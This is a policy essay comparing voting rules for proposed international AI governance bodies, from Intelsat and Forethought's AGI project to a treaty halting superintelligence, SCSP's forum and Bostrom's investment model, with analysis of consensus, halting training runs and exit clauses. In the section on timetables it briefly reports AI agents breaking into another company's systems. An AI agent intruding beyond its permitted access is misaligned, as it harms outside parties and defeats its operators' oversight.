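The original treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), gave each member votes equal to its share of the investment. Any member or group of members with at least a 1.5 percent share had a seat on the committee that ran the organisation. A government could let a telecommunications company invest and vote in its place. The United States used the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company created by Congress, which also managed the satellites for the other members.

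The committee had to seek unanimous agreement. If it failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. On fourteen subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, a proposal needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The treaty did not name the United States as that member, but no other member held nearly as many votes.

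Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. These figures do not fit together. Members that joined later could take no more than 17 percent between them, which would leave the United States with 83 percent of its original share, and 83 percent of 60.1 is only 49.9. An opening share of about 61 percent would fit the minimum, and it gives these results for the fourteen subjects:

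| | United States at 61 percent | United States at 50.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to pass | 73.5 | 63.1 |
| Votes of all other members | 39 | 49.4 |
| Part of those votes the United States needed | 32 percent | 25 percent |
| Votes the others needed to block | More than 26.5 | More than 36.9 |

The United States had a veto in both cases. As its share fell, the threshold fell with it, so the United States needed a smaller fraction of the other members' votes. A fixed threshold of 73.5 would have made it depend more on its allies with each new member.

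On some early decisions, the required margin dropped from 12.5 votes to 8.5 if the committee had not decided within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, according to Forethought, so the European members could delay a decision for two months but not block it permanently. With a full set of new members, the three countries' votes would have shrunk to about 7.1, too few to meet even the lower margin, and the newcomers' 17 votes could have given the United States its 12.5 without any other original member.

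In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The United States wanted the system partly to win support in developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations, so outvoting everyone else would have defeated much of the system's purpose.

The United States insisted on weighted votes in Intelsat, and it kept the first negotiations out of the United Nations because it expected developing countries to want one vote each. Negotiators based the weights on how much they estimated each country would use the satellites, which they derived from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

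### Either of two tests

The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981) took effect in 1973, replacing the temporary 1964 treaty. It created an Assembly of governments and a Meeting of investors. In both, each member had one vote and matters of substance required a two-thirds majority. (Forethought's table of these bodies instead lists weighted votes for the Meeting.) The Assembly dealt with general policy, often by recommendation, while a Board of Governors ran the business.

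The Board had about 20 governors for the larger investors, plus up to five for regional groups of small ones. Their votes followed use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent of the total. The treaty divided any excess equally among the other governors. If the Board could not agree unanimously, a decision of substance needed one of the following:

- the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes
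- the support of all governors but three, whatever votes they held.

This is close to the reverse of a double majority, under which opponents can block a proposal on either count. Blocking one at Intelsat took both more than a third of the votes and at least four governors. The United States had enough votes, with 40 percent, but needed the support of three other governors. On a Board of 24, for example, 21 governors could overrule the United States and two allies. In the 15-state model, the same rule would cut A's share of the votes from 72 percent to 40 and let any 12 of the other states overrule it.

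The United States could have kept its veto by blocking the new treaty, which needed ratification by two-thirds of the members, holding two-thirds of the investment. The United States held more than half of the investment. Forethought explains that it had accepted a later loss of influence in exchange for a quick agreement in 1964. It cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. A holder of frontier AI might not make the same trade if it expected its lead to grow.

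### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would finance one joint project and ban frontier training runs outside it. The proposal is specific enough to test, though Forethought calls it a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

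The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would get 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent. The 15 percent must be their combined share, because the note also reserves 10 percent for countries in good standing and offers 23 percent to later investors, for a total of 100. If the eight divided their share equally, each would have just under 2 percent.

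Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States could veto these, since everyone else together would have at most 48 percent. Any four founders could also block a major decision, even with only 7.5 percent of the equity between them. Later members could not block one even if they bought the whole 23 percent.

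However, not all of the equity would carry votes. Companies could buy part of the 23 percent but would get no vote, and the note does not give votes to the 10 percent for countries in good standing. If the project counted only equity that carries votes, the United States would have much more than 52 percent of the votes.

| Equity that carries votes | Total, in percentage points of equity | United States' share of votes | What it still needs for two-thirds |
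|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52 percent | 14.7 points |
| The founders' and all of the 23 points, bought by countries | 90 | 58 percent | 8 points |
| The founders' and 11 of the 23 points | 78 | 67 percent | Nothing |
| The founders' only | 67 | 78 percent | Nothing |

The project would sell the 23 percent in stages, so it would start at or near the last row. At that point the United States could meet the two-thirds test by itself, and only the count of founders would prevent it from deciding alone. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix leaves out the count of founders and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, which include amendments to the treaty. Under that draft, the United States could amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought more than 11 percent of the equity.

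If equity without votes still counted toward the total and companies bought all of the 23 percent, the founders would have 67 out of a possible 100 votes. That is barely above two-thirds, so any founder with more than a third of one percent could veto a major decision. The method of calculating the total would therefore determine whether the United States needed all eight other founders or none of them.

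The allies' control would also depend on which decisions count as major. These include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and what values and limits to train into it. The draft treaty adds the choice of developer and the enforcement of the agreement, among other things. It does not list changes to the compute limit, initially 10²⁷ calculations, above which members would need the project's permission for their own training runs. It also does not list granting that permission, so the United States could apparently decide both alone.

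Forethought backs up the votes with physical controls. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require at least six founders. This would make it harder for the United States to ignore a vote it had lost, but only as long as it had no complete copy of the weights.

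The note defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, since the likely alternative is American dominance with no international oversight. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also argues against weighting votes by population, because advanced AI could let a country create millions of digital citizens and take control by outnumbering everyone else. It argues against equal votes too, because each of about 100 small countries would then have at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. The number of countries that small is closer to 60, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could also become very unfair if populations changed a lot.

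The most obvious objection is that the founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought concedes that the arrangement would be unjust to most people elsewhere, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any international control. Non-member countries would receive some equity and access to AI services if the members judged them to be still in good standing. The arrangement would be temporary, with a new one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might need its partners even less, and under the draft treaty it could veto any amendment that reduced its share.

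### One vote each on an Executive Council

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. A draft treaty on the book's website would create an International Superintelligence Agency to enforce limits on AI training, large computing clusters and some research. Each party would have one vote in a yearly conference, which would elect ten of the 15 members of an Executive Council. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom.

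Each Council member would have one vote, and none would have a veto. If all 15 voted, eight could order a challenge inspection, which a government can request when it suspects another of cheating. Ten could appoint or recall the agency's head, so the ten elected members could choose the head even if all five permanent members objected. The ten would also make up a quorum, so the permanent members could not stop a vote by staying away.

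The book's treaty gives the main holders far less power than Scher and colleagues' proposal, which would give the United States and China each a veto over Council decisions. Both drafts would let the head of the technical staff tighten compute limits for 30 days in an emergency. Either country could let the tighter limit lapse under Scher and colleagues' draft, while under the book's treaty eight members could keep it in force even if both countries objected.

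The Council would try to reach a consensus on such a change, but if it had not reached one after 24 hours, a majority of those voting would decide.

Equal votes suit this treaty better than they would suit a joint project. Its members would be enforcing a ban, so none could claim extra votes for having invested more in the agency's own AI systems. The permanent seats seem intended to guarantee the most powerful governments a place in every debate. They only roughly match control of AI, since Russia would have one and the Netherlands and South Korea would have to win election.

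The main objection is that the United States and China would together have only two of 15 votes on a treaty that would restrict them more than anyone. The largest economies would also pay most of the agency's costs, because members would contribute on a scale derived from the United Nations' own. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably answer that no country gains from winning a race that kills everyone. A government that agreed might accept the risk of being outvoted, but any other would have little reason to sign, and the voting rule would give it another reason to refuse.

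### Votes for states and companies

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation that works on technological competition with China, would give votes to AI companies as well as governments. Its paper *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* proposes a forum under the G20. The members would be the G20 countries, any other state that is home to a generative AI developer above a certain level of compute, and the developers themselves. They would agree on standards for national regulators to adopt, without a binding treaty.

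States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state's votes would be proportional to the number of qualifying companies it has, with a minimum of one. For example, with 21 states and ten companies (six American, three Chinese and one from the United Arab Emirates), the states would have 28 votes, so the companies would have 14, or 1.4 each if divided equally.

| | Votes of the state | Votes of its companies | Share of all 42 votes |
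|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 8.4 | 34 percent |
| China | 3 | 4.2 | 17 percent |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 1.4 | 6 percent |
| The other 18 states together | 18 | 0 | 43 percent |

Each company has votes of its own and also adds to its home government's votes. The American government would have 14 percent of the votes, but with its companies' support it would have more than a third, enough to block any proposal that needed two-thirds. All ten companies together would have exactly a third, enough to block a proposal only if it needed more than two-thirds. SCSP does not propose a threshold, so it is unclear whether the companies could block a proposal on their own.

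Counting companies also gives countries more votes for having more companies, whatever their size. If one American company in the example split into two and both still qualified, the United States' combined share would rise from 34 to 37 percent without any new compute. A merger would reduce its votes, although the merged company might be more capable than either original company.

SCSP would give governments two-thirds of the votes to keep public interests ahead of private ones, and would add advisory committees of academics and civil society groups. It wants China as a member, partly to keep China from gathering other countries around its own rules. It also prefers voluntary standards because treaties are hard to ratify, especially in the United States. Voluntary standards make the votes easier to accept but less valuable, because a government that lost a vote could ignore the result and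 face only critical reviews by other members and perhaps some loss of investment.

The strongest objection is to giving regulated companies a vote on their own rules. Companies often know the most about the AI systems, but they could share that knowledge through a committee without voting. Comsat could vote at Intelsat because it represented the United States, and it did not give the country a second set of votes.

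### Buying a vote

In the open global investment model, governments and private investors would gain influence over AGI by buying shares in the companies that develop it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a version with one American company, AGI Corp, and notes that the model could also work with several. Anyone in the world could invest, including governments the United States regards as rivals. The company would follow ordinary corporate law but have a stronger board, and the United States would promise not to nationalise it.

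Votes need not be proportional to investment. As an illustration, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares that have the same claim on profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the lowest class, while the higher classes might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The highest class could go to the founders and other key parties.

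With these numbers, someone could control the company with a very small investment. If 0.1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 0.1 percent would have just over half the votes. If 1 percent had 1,000 votes each, they would have 91 percent.

Bostrom also suggests that no country should own more than perhaps 20 percent of the shares. But in the second example, a country that bought 20 percent in the lowest class would have less than 2 percent of the votes. A limit on shares would therefore do little to spread control unless the company also limited votes.

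The government of the country where the company is based could block a decision without owning any shares. It could forbid a product, halt the development of more advanced models or insist on vetting the staff. Bostrom compares the result to a double veto, because the company would have to choose to pursue a project and the government would have to allow it. Foreign investors could have a say in the company's decisions but could not overrule the government.

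Countries might get some protection if data centres were built to run only while receiving regular coded signals from enough of them. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, six countries would have to stop signalling to shut the data centres down. This amounts to a vote in which shutdown is the default, so a country that lost its equipment or missed a deadline would count as voting to stop. Bostrom intends the mechanism to deter the United States from seizing the company, but the same countries could also use it to stop a run they thought was dangerous.

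He argues mainly that the model could start quickly, because investors and courts already know how to protect property rights. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the company's independence. He argues that the model would be fairer than an American government project. He estimates that world stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means that everyone has an equal share and 1 means that one person has everything. A project in which only Americans had a say, in equal shares, would score 0.96.

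This comparison is better evidence about profits than about votes. It assumes that influence follows share ownership, which would not be true with the share classes Bostrom describes. People who own shares through a fund also usually leave voting to its managers. Bostrom cites an estimate that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies.

He accepts that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. Even so, a country with no money to invest would have no vote, however much an accident might harm it. Critics also object that the model would reward the founders and early investors of companies that have made AI more dangerous. Higher taxes on very large gains could reduce that reward but would not change the distribution of votes.

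### Existing forums

The forums where governments already discuss AI have few voting rules to compare with these proposals. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a scientific panel, help for countries with little AI capacity and better coordination, steps that Bostrom considers modest. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is for exchanging views and was not set up to make binding decisions. Talks between the United States and China, which began in Geneva in 2024, need no voting rule because neither government can outvote the other.

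When Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, he did not say how its members would vote. With one vote per state, developing countries could probably outvote China if many of them joined. Votes weighted by contributions or compute would suit China better if the United States stayed out.

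## Consensus, delay and withdrawal

Many international bodies rarely vote. *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of UN General Assembly resolutions pass without a vote. Votes are also very rare at the World Trade Organization (WTO). *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016), a conference draft on 219 bodies, finds that 60 percent of those founded between 1990 and 2012 used consensus as their main rule, compared with 27 percent of those founded between 1945 and 1989. Peace and security bodies use consensus most, so a body for frontier AI probably would too, which might make arguing over weights and thresholds seem pointless.

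### Bargaining with a vote in prospect

The usual reply is that members know how a vote would end and settle for something close to that result. At the IMF this is almost official. The chair of the Executive Board sums up the "sense of the meeting", which Gould points out the IMF defines as a position whose supporters have enough votes to carry it. The chair therefore has to add up the directors' votes without holding a vote. On a plain reading of the definition, directors with 51 percent of the votes can form a consensus in favour of a loan while the rest disagree.

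Other bodies define consensus differently. At the WTO, any member present can prevent it by formally objecting. The International Renewable Energy Agency considers consensus reached if no more than two members object. In the 15-state model, the WTO's definition would let any state block a decision, while under the energy agency's, A and B would need a third state to block one. If votes followed compute and a simple majority was enough, the IMF's definition would make A's position the consensus every time. A treaty that said only that members decide by consensus would therefore leave open who controls the result.

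The IMF is a poor test of whether the voting rule itself matters, because the members with the most votes are also the richest and might get their way under any rule. In *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, Schneider (2011) finds that the results of routine bargaining over money in the European Union depend more on states' political and economic leverage than on the formal rules.

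Trade talks are a better test, because each member has one vote however much it trades. In the 1980s, five developing countries and middle powers blocked a consensus on starting the Uruguay Round. The United States, the European Community and Japan could have called a vote, though Lockwood Payton thinks they would probably have lost it. They renegotiated some of the terms instead. However, Gould notes that the final bargain seems to have suited the United States and the European Community better than the developing countries. The prospect of a vote seems to have helped the majority at the start of the round, but it did not outweigh the market power of the largest traders at the end.

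### Who asks for consensus

Lockwood Payton argues that states press for consensus when they expect to be in the voting minority. Poor countries want it when votes are weighted by wealth, because it gives them some say, and major powers want it when each state has one vote, because they are outnumbered. Consensus also makes it easier for major powers to win support with aid or other favours, since no government has to go on record as having changed its mind.

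The negotiations on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s fit this account. Developing countries made up well over two-thirds of the participants and wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and western European countries wanted a more inclusive rule. The developing countries gave way because the powerful minority would not negotiate under majority voting, and they would have gained much less from a treaty without the main maritime states. Under the compromise, the conference could vote on substantive matters only after a two-thirds majority had found that all efforts at consensus had failed.

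To test the argument more widely, Lockwood Payton collected the original charters of organisations founded after 1943 and looked for rules under which members must seek consensus first and vote if they fail. Eighteen organisations had such rules, including the IMF, the World Bank, the GEF, Intelsat and the WTO. Of these, 78 percent had at least one major power as a founder, compared with 59 percent of the other organisations that could decide without unanimity. The difference is in the expected direction, but if there were no real connection, one at least this large would still arise by chance about 12 times in 100.

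The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. With only 18 cases, the share of bodies with a major power among their founders would fall from 78 to 67 percent if two of them had had none. The paper also gives a total of 186 bodies, but the 68 with unanimity and the 102 with other rules add up to 170, leaving 16 unexplained. The General Assembly and the WTO's predecessor, two of the argument's main examples, are not among the 18 because their consensus rules developed through practice.

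The larger difficulty is that the presence of a major power does not show who asked for consensus. The argument would be wrong if records of the negotiations showed that states sure of a majority had usually proposed the clause and the expected minority had resisted it. Gould's results also raise doubts. United States membership made no significant difference to whether a body used consensus, and banks and funds, most of which weight their votes, were less likely to use it. Gould tested six explanations and found support for only one, that bodies with more democratic founders were more likely to use consensus. Gould argues that elected politicians like to bargain without a public record of how they voted. But Gould counted the rules in force in 2012, not those in the original charters, so the two studies do not test quite the same thing.

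If Lockwood Payton is right, holders of frontier AI would ask for consensus in a body with one vote per state, and non-holders would ask for it in a body that weighted votes by compute. But non-holders would gain little from consensus as the IMF practices it. The political scientist Ngaire Woods thinks consensus at the IMF reproduces the weighted vote and hides it from the public.

### When half a year is too long

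A state that expects to lose a vote can still gain by postponing it. At the GEF, members vote only at the meeting after the one that received the motion, so the wait is usually about half a year. AI developers work on a much shorter timescale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had since paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

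A body on the GEF's ordinary timetable could not have voted in time to begin or end such a pause. After an incident in July, members would have received a motion at the December meeting and voted the following June. The GEF's quicker procedures take at least two to four weeks, so they would hardly have helped.

The comparison shows how much control a timetable can give, though it is a little unfair, since the GEF approves grants and OpenAI could tell its own staff to stop. Suppose a training run lasts 90 days and a danger appears on day 30. If the run may continue until the members vote, a vote six months later comes after training has ended, while one held within two weeks could prevent the last 46 days of training. If the run has to stop until they vote, the slower timetable delays the developer by half a year, even if the members then let the run continue.

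### Three ways to stop a run sooner

A body could let its secretariat order a halt of, say, 14 days without a vote by the members. This would give control to the officials in charge and to the governments that could appoint or dismiss them. The holder would also have some control, because the secretariat could act only on what its inspectors could see. The treaty would have to forbid renewals without a vote, since 26 halts in a row would amount to a year-long ban.

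A powerful state might refuse to give this authority to a competent secretariat. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) argue that the more expert a secretariat is, the less it slants its recommendations and the less a dominant state gains from having extra votes. They conclude that states will take part only if the secretariat's expertise is limited. Their argument is about recommendations but seems even more relevant to orders. It suggests a trade-off for AI, because a secretariat that understood little about a training run would be more likely to stop a safe one or miss a dangerous one.

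Another option is a halt that lapses after a few weeks unless a vote confirms it. Whoever could start the halt would have control for those weeks, and whoever could block the confirmation would have control afterward. In the 15-state model, under the rule requiring 60 percent of compute and 60 percent of members, A could not prevent a short halt of its own run but could block the vote to confirm it. Any seven members could also block that vote. A lapsing halt gives a holder much of the protection of a veto, so holders may accept it more readily than other remedies.

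A halt to a training run would have to last longer than it takes to hold a vote. If the halt lasted 14 days and a meeting took 28 days to arrange, the halt would always expire before members could vote. A government that wanted the run to continue could also prolong the search for consensus until the halt expired. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the date of the vote in advance, whether or not members were still negotiating.

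The members could also set a lower threshold for stopping a run than for resuming it. If *s* votes can stop a run and *r* votes can resume it in a body of *n* members, the two thresholds should satisfy

*s* + *r* > *n*

Suppose five of the 15 states could stop a run and ten could resume it. The ten states that had not voted to stop could restart the run at once, and the five could then stop it again. If stopping a run took six states and resuming it still took ten, the other nine could not restart it. A body that wanted to let fewer than six states stop a run would need to forbid a second halt on the same grounds.

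Thresholds of six and ten would give lasting control to a minority. Any six states could keep a run stopped for as long as they agreed, and the ten non-holders could easily find six votes without any holder. The five holders would be one vote short of stopping a run alone. They would probably accept the arrangement only if some of the votes needed to stop a run had to come from holders. If two of the six had to, for example, B and one other holder could join four non-holders to stop a run in A, but the non-holders could not stop it alone.

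### Losing a vote and leaving

All of these rules depend on a holder obeying decisions it voted against. It could instead leave the body, or remain a member and keep training models. A rule under which it often lost might not change what it did. But if it could never lose, other states would have little reason to join, because they would only be approving its decisions. The Law of the Sea conference finally adopted its Convention in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, but the United States voted against it and has never joined.

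The possibility of leaving also weakens vetoes. Slapin, who studied vetoes in the European Union, argues that they are a real source of power only when leaving is extremely unlikely. Small European states have used vetoes to resist much larger neighbours in treaty negotiations. A non-holder with a veto over training runs in A would have much less power if A could leave without losing much and continue the run.

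### Vetoes and exit clauses as substitutes

Before joining, states that expect to lose votes can ask for a right to leave. In *Insuring the Weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024) studied the founding treaties of international organisations created between 1945 and 2005. They found that the distribution of power among the founders affected whether a treaty contained safeguards, and that vetoes and exit rights were substitutes. In their summary on The Loop, they add that safeguards were more likely where the founders were more unequal.

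An earlier draft of *Insuring the weak* gives the numbers for 264 organisations, including a few founded as late as 2014. Most of the data on voting rules came from Blake and Payton's *Balancing design objectives* (2015).

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41 percent |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57 percent |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77 percent |

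Exit clauses are therefore most common where states have the least protection against being outvoted. The draft does not claim that the voting rule causes the clause, since founders choose both at the same time. The top row may also include some bodies whose members lack a real veto, because Blake and Payton, according to Gould, counted consensus as unanimity.

The draft explains the pattern with a model of two groups of states. The stronger group can outvote the weaker one and use new policies to shift benefits to itself. Suppose the body as first agreed is worth 10 to the stronger group and 4 to the weaker, and the weaker group would lose 3 through retaliation and damage to its reputation if it left without a legal right to do so. The stronger group will take as much as it can without driving the weaker one out.

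| Protection for the weaker group | Stronger group gets | Weaker group gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | −3 |
| A right to leave at no cost | 14 | 0 |
| A veto | 10 | 4 |

Without protection, the stronger group can take 7, because the weaker group would rather lose 3 as a member than lose 3 by leaving. The weaker group foresees this and never joins. A right to leave limits the amount taken to 4. The weaker group is then no worse off than if it had stayed outside, which the model assumes is just enough for it to join. A veto would protect the weaker group completely, but the stronger group prefers to offer a right to leave because it then keeps 14, compared with 10 under a veto.

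According to The Loop, an adviser to the US State Department similarly argued at the founding of the IMF that larger countries would use their votes with more restraint because they knew small countries could leave if their interests were ignored. *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems* (Huysmans, 2018) gives the same kind of explanation for the European Union's exit clause, since countries about to join could no longer count on vetoing every policy.

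A right to withdraw protects a state only if its departure would hurt the remaining members. The IMF needed wide membership to stabilise the world's currencies, but a holder of frontier AI might hardly notice the departure of a country with 0.3 percent of the compute. An exit clause would then give that country little protection. It would have more reason to insist on a share in a veto, or on benefits that a later vote could not take away, such as access to AI systems.

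In a body with one vote per state, the holders could be outvoted, so they would be the weaker group in the model's terms. An exit clause might make it too easy for them to leave. The draft allows for cases where a state gains by leaving while the others remain bound. If membership were worth 4 to a holder, but training without limits while its rivals stayed within their own were worth 5, the holder would leave even if the majority never asked it for anything.

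### Raising the cost of leaving

The members could change this calculation by imposing a loss on any member that leaves. If that loss were 3, the same holder would gain only 2 by leaving, and it would stay as long as it lost no more than 2 from the majority's decisions. Each unit added to the loss from leaving would let the majority ask for one more unit of restraint. Daßler and his co-authors suggest on The Loop that exit clauses could include special penalties for powerful members, because declining powers increasingly extract concessions through vetoes and threats to leave.

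The Montreal Protocol discouraged withdrawal by banning trade in CFCs and halons with countries outside the treaty. The parties later extended the import ban to products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators. A government that left would have lost these markets and supplies. The restrictions cost non-parties more as more countries joined, because fewer remained outside to trade with. They also prevented companies from escaping the controls by moving their factories to a non-party and selling the chemicals back to the parties.

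The Protocol also prevents a government from leaving immediately after losing a vote. Under the amended text, a party must wait four years after taking on the first controls before it can give notice, and its withdrawal normally takes effect a year later. Adjustments usually take effect after six months, so a government that gave notice on the day it learned of an adjustment would still have to comply with it for about six months. A year's notice would matter more for frontier AI, because a holder would have to obey the limits for longer than many training runs last.

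The trade limits exempted non-parties that the Meeting of the Parties found to be complying with the controls. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would have advantages, because a holder that left but kept to the limits would pose no more danger than before. But that holder could also keep its trade without being bound by later votes to tighten the limits. The members could prevent this by requiring outsiders to follow every new limit as well, which would leave a holder little to gain by leaving.

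Trade limits would work best against a holder that depended on the other members. In the 15-state model, C has 3 percent of the compute and could suffer badly if it lost access to chips from A. If A left, the other 14 states would have only 28 percent of the compute and might need A's chips and models more than A needed their business. They could seriously threaten A only if they included the states that control hard-to-replace supplies, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines or Taiwan with its factories.

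Even then, the pressure would build slowly. A could keep using its existing chips for several years, long enough for many training runs. It could also buy extra machines and parts before its membership ended, so the other members would do better to restrict sales from the day A gave notice.
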